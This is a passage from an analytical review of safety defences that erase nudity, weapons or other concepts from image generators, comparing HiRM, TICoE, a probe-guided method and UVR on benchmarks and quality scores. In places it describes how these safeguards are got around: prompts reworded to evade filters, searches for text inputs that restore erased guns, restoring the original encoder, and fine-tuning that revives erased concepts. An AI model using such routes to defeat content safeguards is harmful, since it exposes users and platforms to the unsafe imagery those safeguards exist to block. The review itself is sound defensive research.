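UCE did almost as well on I2P, at 0.9 percent, although it had barely reduced nudity in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark. In this study, the researchers gave every method the same nine words and phrases for nudity. The two studies also used different prompts and detectors, but the longer list may explain much of UCE's improvement. If so, UCE's earlier failure was partly due to having too few words, rather than to words being unable to reach the concept.

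HiRM does not change the denoiser, so its edited encoder can also be used in other models that have the same version of CLIP. Lee and colleagues used it in FLUX.1 without further training. The CLIP score for harmless captions stayed the same, but nudity on I2P fell only from 4.5 to 3.2 percent. FLUX.1 also receives the prompt through T5, which HiRM does not edit.

HiRM also makes the completion test, in which the original model starts a picture and an edited one finishes it, harder to interpret. After five steps by the original, the erased object or style returned in 9 percent of HiRM's pictures, compared with 43 percent of UCE's. Yet HiRM leaves the denoiser unchanged, so it retains everything it learned about churches and parachutes. The score is probably low because the edited encoder supplies a description of something else. In another of the researchers' experiments, the substitute for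 an erased object was an elephant, whereas UCE had used an empty prompt. A low score can therefore mean that misleading text overrode the unfinished picture, even though the model could still have completed it.

### TICoE trains on pictures but removes what the text adds

TICoE does change the denoiser, in this case the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model first writes a set of varied descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". The text encoder turns each into an embedding e_i, and every training step uses a new random mixture of them:

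$$e=\sum_i w_i e_i,\qquad w_i\geq 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The mixture always lies between the original embeddings, so training covers the region around them instead of a few separate points.

The original model also generates 200 pictures of the target from a prompt such as "a photo of gun". Each training step takes one of these pictures, compresses it and adds noise. A small transformer processes the noisy latent at three sizes and adds its output to it, giving a modified latent z′. The edited model trains with ESD's objective, using z′ as the latent and e as the embedding, so it still learns to reverse what the text adds to the predicted noise. The picture determines only the latents the model trains on, and ESD already trained on half-finished pictures of the target.

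The example pictures also come from prompts that name the concept, so they may leave out unsafe pictures that the model would draw only from other words. Pictures generated from "a photo of nudity" will also reflect the model's tendencies in whose bodies it shows and in what poses. Li, Xiong and colleagues say that processing the pictures at several sizes helps the model distinguish the target from things that look similar. But the training includes no pictures of cameras or umbrellas to contrast with guns, so the loss doesn't directly reward that distinction.

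The results are nevertheless good. With ordinary prompts, no pictures showed a gun after Li, Xiong and colleagues erased "gun", and 2 percent showed a church after they erased "church", compared with 44 percent for ESD and 28 percent for UCE. For nudity, the rates were 8 percent for TICoE, 37 for ESD and 56 for UCE, but these are hard to interpret because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. The sample prompts for churches all contain the word "church", and those for guns name a type of gun, so they do not test whether a prompt about a duel would still produce a pistol.

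TICoE's varied descriptions seem to matter more than the way it processes pictures. When tested with a search for text inputs that make the model produce guns again, the full method failed in 2 percent of cases. It failed in 38 percent without the varied descriptions, and in 16 percent without processing pictures at several sizes. The version without that processing may still have trained on the plain example pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate what pictures contribute.

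Pictures can also make an erasure less selective. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that adds example pictures to text-based erasure, also completely removed guns from images generated with ordinary prompts. But afterwards the model drew a recognisable camera for only 40 percent of camera prompts, compared with 93 percent before erasure and 92 percent with TICoE. Guns and cameras are both small dark objects that people hold in their hands, and Li, Xiong and colleagues suspect that Co-Erasing suppressed this shared appearance.

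### A probe decides how much to remove

Han and Lee's method leaves the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and intervenes at every fifth step. It estimates the clean latent from the noisy one, and a small probe scores this estimate for unsafe content. The probe was trained to reproduce the combined scores that NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation tool gave to decoded estimates from 5,000 ordinary runs. A second small network takes the probe's score and summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, and outputs a strength a between zero and one.

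The score does not specify what to remove. For that, like Safe Latent Diffusion, the method uses an extra prediction for an unsafe text. Let Δ_c be the change in predicted noise that the user's prompt causes, compared with an empty prompt, and let Δ_u be the change that the unsafe text causes. For each number j in the latent, the method calculates

$$d_j=\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_{u,j})\,\min\left(|\Delta_{c,j}|,|\Delta_{u,j}|\right)$$

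if the two changes have the same sign and the unsafe one is at least 0.05 in size. Otherwise d_j is zero. It then subtracts 3a·d_j from the guided prediction. Suppose the prompt raises a number by 0.4 and the unsafe text raises it by 0.1. With a = 0.5, the method subtracts 0.15. If the prompt had lowered the number instead, the method would leave it alone.

The second network learns how strongly to intervene by trial and error over 20,000 practice runs. Its reward rises when the probe's score falls, and drops when it intervenes strongly or moves the latent far from its usual course. At the end of a run, it gets more reward if the picture is safe, attractive and true to the prompt. When the strength was fixed at 0.5, the average unsafe score of the worst picture in a batch of 25 rose from 0.68 to 0.76 and picture quality fell, so adjusting the strength helps.

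On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method cut the unsafe rate from 41 to 21 percent on 647 I2P prompts held out of training. SAFREE, which works mainly on the text, also reached 21 percent. Those rates come from the detectors whose outputs the probe was trained to reproduce. Under Q16, which was not used in training, the rate was 20 percent for the new method and 23 percent for SAFREE. On Stable Diffusion 3, both methods had a rate of 22 percent under Q16.

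So the probe adds little for ordinary unsafe prompts. Its advantage was much greater when Han and Lee introduced unsafe content halfway through generation. The new method produced unsafe pictures in 33 percent of these cases, compared with 58 to 69 percent for five other defences. Checking the picture repeatedly is useful when the original prompt seems safe, but the correction still depends on how well the unsafe text describes the problem.

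### UVR looks for unsafe patches

Of these defences, UVR relies on words the least. Yang, Li and colleagues began by measuring attention in FLUX.1, averaging over ten prompts. When the model generates a picture from text, its later blocks draw heavily on the prompt for only about the first three steps. After that, positions in the picture mostly draw on one another. When a related model, FLUX.1 Kontext, edits an existing picture, that picture remains a strong influence for most of the run. A defence that only changes how the model responds to text could therefore miss nudity that comes from the existing picture.

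To describe nudity, the researchers generate two unsafe pictures and have a segmentation tool mark the unclothed parts of the body. They save the attention outputs at those positions from the final denoising step. These saved vectors, 29 in all, are the anchors. During a new run, UVR flags a position if its own attention output O is similar enough to the anchors on average:

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{o\in A}\frac{O\cdot o}{\sqrt{D}}\geq\tau$$

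Here A is the set of anchors, D is the length of each vector, and τ is a threshold that depends on the concept. UVR discards small isolated patches and slightly widens the rest.

At each flagged position i, it then changes the attention calculation to

$$O_i=(1-\alpha)\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\lambda_{ij}a_{ij}\right)V_j+\alpha\,\epsilon$$

where a_ij is the usual attention score between positions i and j, V_j is the value vector at j, and ε is random noise. The factor λ_ij is below one for text and reference tokens and above one for safe parts of the picture. It is meant to make the flagged position draw less on the sources of the unsafe content and more on its safe surroundings. This works as intended only for positive scores, since multiplying a negative score by a number below one raises its weight. When the model generates from text, UVR adds the noise only in the first few steps,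 which leaves time to redraw the area.

On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, UVR cut the number of pictures with detected nudity from 207 to 40. SLD and ESD were close behind, with 46 and 48. UVR's lead was larger on 1,039 prompts reworded to get past safeguards, where it cut the number from 449 to 97. ESD, the next best, cut it to 193. Yang, Li and colleagues report UVR's result on the reworded prompts as an erasure rate of 91 percent, but that figure includes the 590 prompts that had not led to nudity in the first place. The number of pictures with nudity fell by 78 percent. UVR was weaker on violent themes. It reduced the share of relevant pictures showing blood from 68 to 33 percent, and the share showing weapons from 72 to 40 percent.

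When FLUX.1 generates from text, most of UVR's effect comes from the noise, although the paper emphasizes restricting the flow of information. The full method cut the nudity rate from 43 to 9 percent. Without the noise, the rate fell only to 39 percent, and Pikachu still appeared every time. UVR's success is therefore stronger evidence that the anchors find the right places than that the attention changes can cut off a concept. UVR resembles Cassano and colleagues' method, which uses sparse features to locate a horse and then replaces the activations there.

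The editing results are more informative about visual content. With reference pictures made from the reworded prompts, UVR cut the number of unsafe results from 402 to 151, while the best of the other methods left 319. Here the reference picture supplies the nudity and the editing instruction need not mention it, so the anchors must respond to something that unsafe pictures share even without unsafe words. But the reference already shows the content, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model would produce it unprompted.

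### What the usual quality scores miss

All four papers use broad quality scores, such as the CLIP score and FID, to show that their defences leave harmless pictures intact. FID measures the distance between a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones, so lower is better. Yousaf and colleagues compared these scores with two more detailed tests for eight earlier safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. TIFA uses about 25,000 questions to check pictures made from some 4,000 prompts, and GenEval checks for the right objects, colours and numbers. The table shows five of the eight methods. DES is the text-encoder method mentioned earlier, which moves unsafe prompts towards a safe embedding.

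| Method | CLIP score | FID | TIFA (%) | GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 17.2 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 25.5 | 21.9 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| DES | 25.5 | 16.2 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| STEREO | 24.6 | 21.7 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.9 | 20.7 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| MACE | 23.8 | 24.9 | 62.6 | 36.2 |

FID can be badly misleading. DES improved the model's FID but lowered its score in every TIFA category. The CLIP score does better than Yousaf and colleagues' criticism suggests, because it ranks all eight methods in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. But its scale makes losses look negligible. A one-point drop accompanied a 6 percent loss on TIFA for DES and a 3 percent loss for SLD.

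By this rough guide, HiRM's drop of 0.9 points for nudity could correspond to a loss of several percent. Han and Lee's method lost about three points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly more than AdvUnlearn did. The studies may use different versions of CLIP, so their points are not exactly comparable. UVR's CLIP score did not fall, and a separate score from a vision-language model hardly changed, from 87.48 to 87.44, as one would expect of a defence that acts only on flagged patches. Li, Xiong and colleagues give no CLIP score for the unedited model. None of the four papers reports TIFA or GenEval, so the loss of detail from these defences is still unknown.

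Yousaf and colleagues trace the hidden damage to the text embeddings, which makes their explanation especially relevant to HiRM. They measure how widely the embeddings of B harmless prompts spread:

$$S=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Each z_i is an embedding scaled to length one, and z̄ is their average. DES reduced the spread S to 80 percent of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72 percent. If "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" move closer together, the denoiser has less information to tell them apart. Within DES, the spread shrank most for prompts about food, whose TIFA scores also fell the most. TIFA scores also fell more in the categories where prompts' nearest neighbours changed most.

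The correlation could have another cause, but the researchers also added one penalty for losing spread and another for changing the similarities between neighbouring prompts. DES's TIFA score then rose from 71.6 to 75.4, close to the unedited model's 76.3, while the average success rate of unsafe prompts stayed near 1 percent, so much of the damage was avoidable. Lee and colleagues found that after HiRM erased "Van Gogh", the names of other styles activated mostly the same neurons as before, but an edit that preserves single names may still blur a phrase such as "three red vases".

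### Statues, swimmers and open weights

Even TIFA would probably miss the most important harm done by erasing nudity, because its categories include animals, food, materials and counting, but not medicine or art. The four papers' main results don't report rates for anatomical drawings, breastfeeding or classical sculpture either. Li, Xiong and colleagues show pictures of yoga and showering that survived the erasure of nudity, but they don't say how often such pictures survived.

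A defence may even score better on these detectors for causing this kind of damage. Lee and colleagues configured NudeNet to count a man's bare chest as nudity. They also had a vision-language model rate pictures for safety, and in one of their examples it gave a white statue of a nude woman the lowest possible score, the level for severe violations. A defence that removed every such statue would look safer on this measure. Han and Lee's probe learned partly from NudeNet, so it may have a similar bias.

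UVR's anchors depend on two pictures. Yang, Li and colleagues observe that the model's unsafe pictures over-represent women, so anchors taken from them may work less well on men's bodies. Using eight pictures instead of two lowered the nudity rate only from 9.3 to 8.9 percent, but that average would not reveal a difference between groups. They recommend UVR for content that is unacceptable in any context, and human oversight or context-aware moderation for medical, artistic or journalistic pictures.

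All four defences need access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model through an interface cannot add them. The model's owner can add them with a modest amount of extra computing time. UVR lengthens generation from 19 seconds to 21 for a safe picture and 25 for an unsafe one, and training TICoE takes 52 minutes.

Models with openly released weights are harder to defend. UVR and Han and Lee's method are extra programs that run beside an unchanged model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. HiRM also leaves the denoiser unchanged, and the original CLIP encoder is public, so a user could put it back. Lee and colleagues intend their method for services where a provider or platform controls the model. TICoE is harder to remove because it alters the denoiser. However, it trains with nearly the same loss as ESD, and concepts that ESD had erased returned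 after fine-tuning on other pictures.

### Words against pictures on equal terms

These results do not establish whether pictures identify a concept better than words do. A fair test would erase the same concept from two copies of one model, using the same loss, the same layers and equal amounts of data. One copy would learn from prompts that name the concept, and the other from pictures paired with an empty prompt. People would have to choose those pictures for what they show, because if the pictures were generated from the concept's name, a word would still define the target.

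The experimenter would then adjust the strength of each version until both did equal harm to similar concepts. Otherwise one version could score better just by removing more, as STEREO did when it removed dogs along with nearly every breed. The experimenter would then give both models indirect prompts, such as prompts about jockeys for "horse". If the picture-based version left fewer horses, it would have reached visual content that the name does not cover. If the two did equally well, a good set of words would be enough for that concept, whatever form the model's knowledge takes.

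None of these papers makes that comparison. Moon and colleagues came near it in one respect when they tested CASE, comparing directions from text embeddings with directions from activations, but both sets came from the same prompts. Among the four defences, the closest attempt is by Li, Xiong and colleagues, who gave seven methods the same varied descriptions of guns. In the table, "recovered" is the share of cases in which a search for text inputs brought guns back. "Related concept kept" appears to refer to cameras.

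| Method | Uses example pictures | Guns from ordinary prompts (%) | Guns recovered (%) | Related concept kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | No | 2 | 20 | 60 |
| UCE | No | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Co-Erasing | Yes | 0 | 8 | 30 |
| TICoE | Yes | 0 | 2 | 92 |

TICoE scores best on every measure, so its lead over ESD is not just the result of a more destructive edit. But it also mixes the descriptions differently, and its pictures came from the word "gun". Co-Erasing suppressed guns better than ESD and UCE but did more damage, and the researchers did not test a version weakened enough to do equal damage. The sample prompts name the weapon, and guns are only one concept.
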